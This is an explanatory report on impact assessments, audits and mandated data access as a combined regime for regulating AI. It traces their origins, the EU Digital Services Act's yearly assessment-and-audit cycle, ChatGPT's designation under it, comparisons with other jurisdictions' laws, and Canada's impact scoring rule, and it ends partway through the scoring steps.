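# Audits, Impact Assessments and Mandated Data Access as a Combined Regime for Regulating AI

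## What the three instruments are and how they came to be combined

Impact assessments, audits and mandated data access are three instruments for finding out how an AI system affects people and who should be held responsible. An impact assessment is a documented study of the harms a system may cause and the measures against them, usually carried out by the company or agency responsible for the system. An audit examines a system or company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. Mandated data access gives outsiders, either public authorities or qualified researchers, a legal right to information that a company would otherwise keep to itself. All three originated outside AI. Since about 2020 lawmakers have combined them, sometimes in a single statute, and in 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the technology industry, called the combination "an emerging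 policy regime".

Suppose a company has built software that reads job applicants' CVs, scores every applicant and passes the top tenth to human recruiters. The table shows what each instrument would involve for this company. Data access is split in two because regulators and researchers use it for different purposes.

| Instrument | Who acts | When | On what information | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
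| Impact assessment | The company | Usually before it puts the software to use, and again when it changes it | Its own design records, tests and consultations | Its managers, and a regulator or the public where the law says so |
| Audit | Company staff, a paid contractor or an outsider | Usually once there is working software to test | Anything from full internal records to outputs alone, depending on the auditor | The company, its customers, a regulator or the public |
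| Regulator access | A public authority | During supervision or an investigation | Documents, data, explanations or use of the software, on demand | The authority, which decides whether to enforce the law |
| Researcher access | Qualified outside researchers | When they have a project that meets the legal conditions | The data that the project needs | The public, through published findings |

### Assessing and auditing

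*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the US research institute Data & Society, defines impact assessment as documenting an undertaking, evaluating the impacts it might cause and assigning responsibility for them. The report uses "impact" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean something an assessor can measure. If a hiring algorithm has different error rates for men and women, that difference is an impact, while the harm is being unfairly excluded from the job. Because someone has to choose what to measure, a poor choice can hide a harm completely.

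Suppose the screening company counts an error whenever its system rejects a candidate its experienced recruiters would have accepted. It may find few errors, spread evenly between men and women, while the system still shuts out people those recruiters have always undervalued. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma, meaning that a system can do harm either by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified.

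The report also follows the sociologist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Many voluntary assessments do not meet this condition. A company that assesses its own software and shows the result to nobody may learn something useful, but the assessment does not make it accountable to anyone, because the company is both actor and forum.

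An audit is usually narrower than an impact assessment. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it as a comparison between a product's behaviour and clearly stated expectations, standards or claims, whereas an impact assessment leaves room for open-ended questions about consequences and trade-offs. The screening company's assessor would ask whom the software might hurt and how, while its auditor might check whether the share of women who reach the top tenth falls within a limit fixed beforehand. That limit could come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the company's own description of its product.

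Who writes the criteria matters a lot. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Tréhu cite the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements, which often require a company to obtain an outside "assessment" of its privacy programme. The assessor measures the company against the company's own goals. Google submitted one such assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

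Lawmakers and scholars do not clearly separate these terms. The German Marshall Fund paper notes that "audits" in a legal provision may mean either self-assessments or rigorous reviews by an independent body with access to data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI auditing in the EU, uses the term even more broadly, counting risk assessments and regulators' inspections among its five types of audit. When a politician promises that AI systems will be audited, it helps to check which of these the law requires.

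### First-, second- and third-party audits

Audits are usually sorted by the auditor's relationship to the company. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) set out this scheme in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of the young auditing field. They catalogued 189 organisations, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading figures. Several of their examples come from hiring.

In a first-party audit, the company's own staff examine the system. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case became public in 2018. Internal auditors can look at nearly everything, and they work close to the engineers who would have to fix any faults. But companies rarely publish these audits, so outsiders seldom learn what the auditors found or whether anyone acted on it.

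In a second-party audit, a company pays a contractor to audit it. Two vendors of candidate-screening services, pymetrics and HireVue, each commissioned one. At pymetrics, the researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the code and tested it on deliberately biased data. They published their methods and results with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. Other researchers then objected in an open letter that pymetrics was marketing the paper as a "third-party audit". HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The two audits used different methods and had different rules on who could read the results.

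A third-party auditor has no contract with the company. Journalists, academics and campaign groups do most of this work. An outsider could test the screening company by sending in pairs of invented CVs, identical except for a man's or a woman's name, and comparing which ones led to interviews. Third-party auditors can publish freely, but Data & Society explains that they can normally examine only a system's outputs, while a contractor can also examine its inner workings.

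Definitions of a "third-party" audit differ. Raji and colleagues reserve the term for audits by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to carry them out, and note that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues class any auditor on the company's payroll or under contract to it as a first or second party. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote both papers in the same year, which suggests how unsettled the vocabulary was. This report uses the Costanza-Chock definition from here on. Under it, the "independent" audits that the EU now requires of large online platforms are second-party audits, because the platform selects and pays the auditor.

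### Access by law

Mandated access lets people outside the company see some of what insiders can see without making them its contractors. With regulator access, an authority that suspected the screening company of discrimination could require it to provide the scores of last year's applicants, the data behind the model and an explanation from its engineers. The authority would normally be looking for a specific breach of the law. AI Now gives the example of the Australian competition regulator, which examined the travel website Trivago's algorithms alongside other evidence to establish whether the company had violated a clearly defined standard.

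Researcher access allows people to study questions that regulators have not yet thought to ask. A labour economist might want several years of scores, with names removed, to see whether the software marks down people who took time off to raise children. Researchers do not need to suspect a particular breach. But somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher and what counts as research, and a company with something to hide will want both definitions to be narrow.

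### Where the instruments came from

Impact assessment began in environmental law with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which introduced it for building projects that involve the federal government. Decades of litigation, legislation and scholarship widened the list of things an assessor must consider. A single assessment may now cover chemical pollution, traffic, archaeological remains and which neighbourhoods have borne such burdens before. The E-Government Act of 2002 applied the idea to privacy, requiring US federal agencies to study the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal information and publish the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation extended a similar duty to private companies whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. These companies must do the assessment before they start using the data and give it to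 the data protection authority on request. The authority can also inspect companies, seize documents and impose fines.

In 2018 AI Now proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies that buy automated systems, five years before it began criticizing the approach. Canada's government adopted a version in 2019, an electronic questionnaire that gives each federal system a risk score. That year members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required assessments from private companies above a certain size. It did not pass, and its sponsors tried again in 2022.

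Auditing came from finance, where US law dates to the Securities Act of 1933 and became stricter with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Investors rely on an accountant who has inspected a company's ledgers rather than inspecting them themselves. Likewise, a job applicant need not understand a machine-learning model if a qualified person has tested it and will vouch for the result.

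Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care, transport and telecommunications. Nearly all had specific standards for what auditors should check, and all gave auditors some way to get confidential information. Third parties who examined AI products had neither. I would not expect AI auditors to do for algorithms what accountants do for balance sheets until they have both.

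Third parties did have a record of finding problems. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to check a commercial system that scored defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. The system wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled a new set balanced by gender and skin type. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in the new set and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

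Buolamwini and Gebru needed no cooperation from the vendors, because they could use the products as any customer would. Within seven months all three vendors had released new versions with smaller gaps. In August 2018, rival products from Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not covered, still misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively, which suggests that public embarrassment contributed to the repairs.

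Outside researchers could do only so much alone. Companies that disputed such findings could cite design details that the researchers had no means of checking, as Data & Society observes. They could also cut off researchers' access, as Meta did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Such episodes were a reason to add a legal right of access to the duties to assess and to audit.

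### AI Now's description of the regime

By 2023 AI Now could point to all or large parts of the combination in several places. The EU had adopted a law that provided for audits and gave regulators and researchers access to data. In the US, one bill before Congress proposed impact assessments and another proposed data access for researchers, while NIST, the standards agency, endorsed independent audits in a voluntary framework. AI Now thought the approach had spread partly because companies minded it less than outright bans, and feared that it would crowd out stronger rules.

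It found that the three instruments share certain features. They respond to what people call the black-box problem, the worry that outsiders cannot diagnose harm without access to a system's technical components and logic. They focus on how a system performs, generally in technical terms, and mostly do not examine the business model. An auditor of the screening software would test whether it treats men and women alike, but probably would not ask whether anyone should sort applicants this way to save on recruiters. The instruments are also procedural, in that they require the company to inspect, document, evaluate or disclose. A substantive rule would instead limit what a company may do, for instance by forbidding employers to score applicants' facial expressions. The three instruments mainly address discrimination, deception, privacy and security, while efforts to open up company data to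 promote competition proceed separately.

This description fits some cases better than others. *Gender Shades* exposed a serious fault without access to anyone's code, so the black box is less of an obstacle to finding some harms. The EU's law also goes well beyond technical performance, requiring large platforms to consider effects on elections, minors and fundamental rights. AI Now acknowledged that this standard was very broad, but worried that the breadth would let companies and auditors choose the issues least threatening to them. The point about procedure holds up better, because even where the law obliges a platform to reduce a risk, it leaves much of the choice of how to the platform.

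### The two EU laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, binds online intermediaries, the businesses that carry other people's content or help users find it. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* (2026) puts their number at 28. ChatGPT joined the list as a search engine on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to do so, and has until January 2027 to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now cover its search function as risk assessment, mitigation, independent audit, data access and transparency reporting.

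The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems whether or not they are connected to online platforms. It binds providers (companies that develop AI systems or models), deployers (organisations that use them), importers and distributors. Its duties increase with risk, and it sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The screening company falls outside the DSA because sorting its own applicants does not make it an intermediary. Under the AI Act, it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, because the Act classifies AI for employment as high-risk. Most of the resulting duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027.

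## How the three parts join in the Digital Services Act, and how other laws compare

The DSA's heaviest duties follow a yearly cycle. A very large service assesses its own risks and acts on them, pays an auditor to check the work, and replies to the auditor. Most of the paperwork then becomes public. Regulators and researchers can request data at any point. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces the text of the law, and the table lists the steps the law sets out. "Coordinator" means the Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that applies the DSA in the EU country where the company is established.

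| Step | What comes in | What goes out | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation (Article 33) | User numbers, usually the company's own | A Commission decision | Duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company | The company, the coordinator, the public |
| Risk assessment (34) | The company's knowledge of its design, algorithms, moderation, advertising and data practices | A report, with supporting documents kept for three years | By the day the duties start, then yearly, and before certain launches | The Commission, the coordinator and the auditor; later the public |
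| Mitigation (35) | The risks in the assessment | Changes to the service, and a description of them | No separate date | The same readers |
| Audit (37) | The assessment, internal data, interviews and tests | A report with an opinion | Yearly; the first within a year of the duties starting | The company, the Commission and the coordinator; later the public |
| Reply to the auditor (37) | The auditor's recommendations | An audit implementation report | One month after the recommendations arrive | The same readers |
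| Publication (42) | All the reports above | Public versions, sometimes redacted | Three months after the company receives the audit report | Anyone |
| Regulator access (40, 67–72) | A request or an inspection order | Data, documents and explanations | Set in the request | The Commission or the coordinator |
| Researcher access (40) | An approved research project | Data, and eventually free publications | Set in the request | Vetted researchers, then the public |
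| Board report (35) | Company reports, studies and outside submissions | An overview of risks and measures | Yearly | Companies, auditors, the public |
| Enforcement (73–76) | Evidence from any earlier step | Findings, orders and fines | None | The company and the public |

### From user numbers to an auditor's opinion

Designation starts with a user count. If the Commission relies on information other than the company's own figures, it must give the company ten working days to comment. Companies have challenged their designations in court, so far without success. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists defeats in the EU's General Court for the retailers Amazon and Zalando, which have both appealed, and for the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. By then the Commission had ended Stripchat's designation, as it must when a service stays below 45 million users for a full year.

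The risk assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. The law does not define that phrase, so the company decides which launches qualify, and the auditor reviews the decision months later.

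Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. It lists eleven kinds, including redesigning an interface, testing a recommender system and verifying users' ages, but makes none of them compulsory for every service. The choice of measures therefore depends heavily on the assessment. A company that overlooks a risk will not plan any measures against it, and the risk will stay overlooked unless an auditor, a regulator or a researcher notices it.

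The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, requires auditors to look for such omissions. They must judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately, whether and how it tested its assumptions with the people most affected, and how it dealt with each risk before and after it introduced a measure. The company must give them access to its data, test environments, staff and premises. Under the DSA, an audit firm may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, audit it for more than ten consecutive years, or take a fee that depends on the result.

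The auditor's criteria are less independent of the company than the auditor is, because they are based on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance, which it hands over before the audit begins. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is poor, the right conclusion under the rules is "positive with comments". The American privacy assessments of Google similarly measured the company against its own goals. However, DSA auditors also have a list of questions that the company did not write, which should make it harder to pass on a technicality.

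The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why, in what the profession calls a disclaimer of opinion. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor adds recommendations. The company may reject a recommendation, but its reply must give reasons and describe any alternative steps it has taken.

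Auditors may also draw on what outside researchers have found. Recital 92 of the DSA says they should be able to use "other sources of objective information, including studies by vetted researchers". Recitals only explain a law, but the European Commission's binding audit rules give the same permission. Under those rules, auditors must analyse the company's risk assessment and its supporting documents, as well as the Board's yearly reports where they exist. They may also analyse research that vetted researchers have made public, but they don't have to. An auditor can therefore ignore a highly critical study without breaking the rules, and a study that takes two years to complete will miss two yearly audits.

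### What becomes public, and when

Regulators receive each report as soon as the company completes it, but the public sees the reports only after the audit. The European Commission's questions and answers on these reports say that publishing them together lets people compare the company's account of its risks with the auditor's. This comparison does not always work, because the company must publish its latest assessment, which the auditor may not have examined yet.

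There is a larger gap in the first year, because the duty to publish depends on an audit report, and the first report comes only after the rules have applied for a year. The 19 services that the Commission designated in April 2023 wrote their first assessments that August and September, but the first they had to publish were their 2024 assessments. The Commission encourages companies to release the earlier ones but does not require it.

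The Commission has itself been reluctant to release such documents. In one case, it withheld a risk assessment report under a general presumption against disclosure, without assessing that particular report. The European Ombudsman's preliminary view was that this was maladministration. The Commission kept to its position and added that secrecy protected the purpose of the audit.

Companies may also remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the published versions. They must send regulators the complete text with a reason for each cut. The Commission wants the cuts blacked out so that readers can see how much is missing, and it may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the DSA.

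### What regulators, researchers and the Board add

Regulators can check the yearly reports themselves. They can demand the data they need to assess compliance and require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The Commission can also question the auditors.

Researchers apply to a coordinator, which vets them and sends the request for data to the company. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the adequacy of the measures against them, which are also the subjects of the company's own assessment. If a company reports that a new setting has reduced teenagers' exposure to material on self-harm, a vetted researcher can request data to test that claim. The company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in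 its security or in the protection of confidential information.

The coordinators and the Commission work together in the European Board for Digital Services, which has to summarise this material each year. The second report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), dated 1 July 2026, covers the year from 17 February 2025. The Board drew on risk assessments for 23 platforms and two search engines, audit reports, companies' replies to their auditors, commissioned studies and submissions from civil society. It placed risks to minors among the most prominent, including grooming, addictive design and unsafe account settings. It also said that generative AI can worsen such risks, citing sexual deepfakes and concerns about the effect of chatbots on minors' mental well-being.

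The report includes some risks that no company had identified, provided that several independent experts had corroborated them, which is a useful check on self-assessment. But the Board worked from the published, redacted versions of the assessments and audits, although the Commission and the relevant coordinators hold the complete texts. Article 35 also requires the report to identify best practices, and neither edition has singled any out. The second edition warns that nothing in it is guidance on compliance. Auditors must still analyse the report, which lists risks but gives no standard for judging whether a company has handled them well.

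Research based on newly opened data had contributed little by then. The Board expects future editions to have a stronger scientific basis, for instance through data obtained under Article 40. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) observed of the first edition that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems more than two years after the DSA came into force. The second edition drew on more outside submissions but again started from what the companies had written.

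### From the reports to a fine

The European Commission uses the risk assessments as evidence. It lists Meta's risk assessment reports, internal data and documents, answers to information requests, scientific research and interviews with experts in the background to its July 2026 preliminary findings against the company. The list does not include audit reports, though the Commission did not present it as complete.

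An inadequate risk assessment can itself breach the DSA. The European Commission (2026) took the preliminary view in April that Instagram and Facebook must change how they assess risk, in a case about children under 13 using the services. It has also fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed the fine on 28 May 2026 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case, and over two years a company can complete two more rounds of assessment before it learns that the first was inadequate.

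Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for supplying misleading information. The Commission can also fine companies for breaking the access rules. Its €120 million fine on X in December 2025 covered failures in the platform's advertising repository, and eucrim reports that the same decision found X in breach for not giving researchers effective access to public data. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments, the DSA's equivalent of a settlement, from TikTok on advertising transparency.

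When a company breaches one of the special duties of very large services, Article 75 requires an action plan that includes an independent audit of the company's compliance with it. The Commission can impose further penalties if it judges from the audit that the company has not carried out the plan. This is the most direct link between an auditor's conclusion and a sanction in the DSA's cycle.

### ChatGPT's first cycle

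ChatGPT will test whether a cycle designed around social networks, shops and conventional search engines suits an AI system. According to the Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search over the six months to 31 March 2026. PPC Land puts Google Search at 364 million and Microsoft's Bing at 119 million. Designating ChatGPT's search feature was delayed because the Commission first had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. User numbers had little to do with the delay, since the feature had already passed 120 million by October 2025.

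The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* names Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, as the coordinator for ChatGPT. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the special duties take effect in January 2027. The first audit period also starts then, and the auditor must finish its report within a year. The law allows another three months for publication, so OpenAI could wait until about the end of March 2028, 19 months after designation, to publish a risk assessment of ChatGPT. Even then, the law would require it to publish a later assessment, not the one due in January 2027.

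Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this assessment should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. Article 34 requires attention to regional and linguistic differences, so OpenAI might ask whether a voter asking in Slovak about an election gets answers as accurate and well sourced as one asking in English. The assessment should also cover media pluralism, because a reader who gets a full answer from ChatGPT may never visit the newspaper that did the reporting. It should cover advertising too, which arrived in ChatGPT across Europe in August 2026, and OpenAI will have to publish a searchable repository of the advertisements.

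The duty to assess a feature before launching it could be the most demanding. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that generative AI systems change quickly through model updates and new features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them under the DSA. If a new model counts as a feature likely to have a critical impact, OpenAI will owe the Commission an assessment before each major release in the EU. Otherwise, OpenAI could replace the model that writes every answer and not examine the consequences until the next yearly assessment. The first reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, because a new model can change the answers people get on every subject at once.

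Auditors have somewhat more guidance. The Commission's audit rules mention applications built on large language models, "such as chat functionalities", and direct the auditor to assess the quality of the company's own controls first and choose tests accordingly. Where the controls are weak, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments. An auditor of ChatGPT might repeatedly ask it the same few hundred medical or electoral questions, in several languages, and compare the error rates with those OpenAI reports.

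Researchers could ask for data on which websites ChatGPT cites, how often users follow the links and how both vary by country. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect similar work on ChatGPT. The separate right to data that are publicly accessible on a service's interface may yield less, because ChatGPT writes its answers for one person in a private conversation, while a post on a social network is often visible to anyone.

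### Whether the chat function counts

Most people do not use ChatGPT mainly to search the web. Someone might ask about the side effects of a medicine and get an answer the model wrote without looking anything up, then ask the same model in the same window whether the manufacturer has recalled the medicine this week and get an answer with links. If the DSA's special duties apply only to the search function, OpenAI may have to assess the risks of only the second answer.

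Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* raised the question of whether live search was an independent service or part of a larger one before the designation. The Commission has not clearly answered. It calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", and Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

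The case for including chat relies on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Chat and search share a model and an interface, so it is natural to call one a related system of the other. The Commission also said that its investigative powers extend, where applicable, to "any related system".

However, the user count that justified the designation includes only people who used search. The legal definition, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, covers a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", which a model answering from its training does not do. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* likewise compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website. Snapchat is a precedent for a narrow reading, since the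 Commission designated it for its social network and not its messaging.

Even supporters of designation relied on the distinction. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a written answer can count as a search result because the DSA's definition allows results "in any format". The article also had to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary, so it considered the search function separately from ChatGPT's other functions and treated the feedback that ChatGPT stores as hosted content. That argument would be harder to make for a conversation in which the model produces all the text itself.

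The dispute matters less for some risks than for others. Search answers come from the underlying model, so OpenAI can hardly assess them without examining how it trained the model and how the model behaves. The assessment would therefore cover a political bias in the model on either reading. The difficult case is a lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night and never triggers a search. The DSA lists effects on minors and mental well-being among its risks, but this use has the weakest link to search, the function that brought ChatGPT under the rules. OpenAI will have to decide in its first assessment which uses to cover, and because it does not have to publish that document, outsiders may not learn what it decided until 2028.

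### How other laws compare

Other laws contain some of the same parts but usually don't connect them. The table compares the DSA with the EU AI Act and five measures from outside the EU. New York City's Local Law 144 governs automated hiring tools. California's privacy regulator has issued rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. Colorado's statute covers AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, and South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI across the economy.

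| Law and current version | Own assessment | Audit | Regulator access | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: special duties in application since August 2023 | Yes, yearly and before critical launches | Yes, yearly, by an outside firm | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model duties since August 2025; most high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Yes, with different duties for providers, some deployers and the most capable models | Mostly a provider's check of its own system; an outside body for some biometric systems | Yes, including data sets and, under conditions, source code | No general right |
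| New York City Local Law 144: enforced since July 2023 | No | Yes, a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | No special right | No, but a summary of the audit is public |
| California privacy rules: in force since January 2026, with later dates for several duties | Yes, for risky uses of personal data | Cybersecurity only | Yes, the full assessment on request | No |
| Colorado: a 2026 statute replaces the 2024 AI Act from 1 January 2027 | No; the 2024 act required one | No | Limited to enforcement by the attorney general | No |
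| Canada's directive: in force since 2019, amended in 2025 | Yes, and the department publishes it | Peer review for systems with higher impact | Yes, including a right to test suppliers' software | No, but assessments are public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: in force since 22 January 2026 | Encouraged for high-impact AI | No; certification is voluntary | Yes, through the ministry's investigations | No |

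The company that screens job applicants with its own software would face different parts of the combined regime in New York and California. In New York it would pay an independent auditor to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it would not have to consider other harms. In California it would write a risk assessment that the privacy regulator could demand to see. No auditor would have to check that assessment, because the audit in California's rules covers the security of the company's data.

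Under the EU AI Act, it would manage risks as a provider and certify its own compliance. It would probably not have to assess effects on fundamental rights, because that duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. An ordinary private employer is none of these. Authorities could inspect the system, but academics would have no right to its data.

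A legislature can easily remove one of the three parts, as Colorado's did with impact assessments. Its 2024 act would have required companies that use high-risk AI to complete these assessments every year. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower statute focused on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. The state will therefore learn less about how the software treats applicants as a group, although rejected applicants should learn more about the decisions in their own cases.

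Canada's directive comes closest to the DSA in making the parts depend on one another. The risk score from a department's questionnaire determines whether experts must review the system and how much human involvement each decision needs. Departments must also preserve the government's right to let outsiders audit proprietary software. But the directive governs only the federal administration, so a private employer in Toronto could screen job applicants with the same software without completing the questionnaire. South Korea's law would cover that employer because hiring counts as a high-impact use, but the employer would only have to make an effort to assess the effects on people's rights. The South Korean government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

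## Impact assessments

Canada's questionnaire, which is mostly multiple-choice, and the DSA's yearly reports, which can run to more than 100 pages, both count as impact assessments. EU law also requires a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and will require a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act. All four follow roughly the same steps, but they differ in how much they leave to the assessor's judgement and in who can object to the result.

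### From trigger to revision

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* lists ten things that a law on impact assessments has to settle, including what triggers an assessment. Under the GDPR, the company that screens job applicants must do one because its software evaluates people systematically and automatically, and the results lead to decisions that significantly affect them. The company has to finish the assessment before it processes the first CV, so someone there must realise in time that the rule applies. The DSA requires an assessment every year and extra ones for critical launches. The European Board for Digital Services says companies must publish the extra assessments along with the yearly one.

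The screening company next decides how much to examine. If it looks only at the model that produces the scores, it may find them mostly sensible. If it also looks at how people use the scores, it will notice that recruiters never open an application from outside the top tenth, so nobody catches a score that is wrongly low.

The company then has to work out whom the software might hurt. Its staff can find some harms by testing, such as lower scores for women. They are less likely to think of others, such as the software misreading foreign qualifications, unless they ask people outside the company. The GDPR requires companies to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and Recital 90 of the DSA includes the same qualification on involving users and affected groups. In both cases the company judges what is appropriate.

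Rating the harms involves the most judgement. An assessor usually scores how severe and how probable a harm would be, and combines the two scores into an inherent risk. The assessor then lowers this figure to account for the company's safeguards, which gives the residual risk. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, followed TikTok's 2025 assessment through these steps. TikTok grouped several dangers to well-being into one category, "Online Engagement Risks", including spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others, and seeing many similar videos in a row. It rated the whole category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, which gave an inherent risk of medium-high. After accounting for its safeguards, TikTok rated the residual risk as medium.

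These ratings are of little use to readers because a single set covers every danger in the category, for minors and adults alike. Readers cannot tell whether TikTok thinks a 14-year-old who sees fifty videos about dieting is in more danger than an adult who stays up too late. TikTok also says little about how it studied what people see after watching a first video on a sensitive subject.

The evidence for the lower residual rating of medium is even weaker. TikTok's main safeguard against repetitive feeds is "dispersion", which spaces out videos that are harmless individually but may be harmful in large numbers. But to support the rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether users still get repeated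 videos on the same theme.

Someone senior should take responsibility for the result. The GDPR requires a company to seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. Under Article 41 of the DSA, a compliance unit independent of the business side must make sure that the company identifies and reports its risks properly, and top management must review the company's approach to those risks at least once a year. The four designs differ beyond these shared features.

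### Four designs compared

| Design | Who must do it, and when | What it contains | Who approves or receives it | What the public sees | When it needs revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data, before a use likely to put people's rights at high risk | The planned use, why it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people and the safeguards | The data protection authority can ask for it; the organisation must consult the authority if the risk stays high | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it | When the risk changes |
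| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for certain credit and insurance decisions, before first use; applies from 2 December 2027 | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, human oversight, and plans in case harm occurs | The deployer notifies the national authority that supervises AI products | A summary in an EU database, for most public authorities | When any of these details changes |
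| Systemic risk assessment (DSA, Article 34) | Very large services, yearly and before critical launches | Risks from the design, functioning and use of the service | The Commission and the coordinator receive it, and an auditor checks it | The report, sometimes with redactions, after the audit | Every year |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments, when they begin to design a system and again before launch | Answers to fixed questions about risks and safeguards | The score determines how senior an official must approve the system | The results, on a government website | When the system's function or scope changes |

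Only the GDPR's version regularly gives an outside authority a say before processing starts. If the screening company concludes that applicants would face a high risk even with its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to give advice and can take six more in complex cases. The authority can also forbid the processing. But the company has to consult it only if the company itself rates the remaining risk as high, so a company that wants to avoid a wait of up to 14 weeks has a good reason to rate that risk as medium.

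The AI Act's version addresses a different problem, that organisations often use systems they did not build. A city government that bought the CV software would know how its recruiters used the scores but would depend on the vendor to learn how the model behaves. Under the Act, deployers must take the provider's information into account and may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's own. This saves small public bodies a lot of work. It could also mean that one vendor supplies the substance of every customer's assessment, so any harm the vendor missed would be missing from all of them.

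The DSA requires companies to answer the broadest questions but gives them the fewest instructions for doing so. Companies must consider severity and probability, but the DSA provides no template or severity scale. Canada's impact assessment tool, by contrast, includes a severity scale.

### Canada's scoring rule

A Canadian department answers fixed questions about its planned system, and most answers carry points. Risk questions cover the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision. For example, a decision whose effects are reversible adds one point, and an irreversible one adds four. Mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consultation, tests for bias, a record of each decision and a way for people to challenge it. The tool then calculates an impact level:

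1. It adds up the risk points and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum. This is the raw impact score.
2. It does the same for the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation score is 80% or more, it takes 15% off the raw impact score. If not, the raw score stands.
4. It converts the result into a level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

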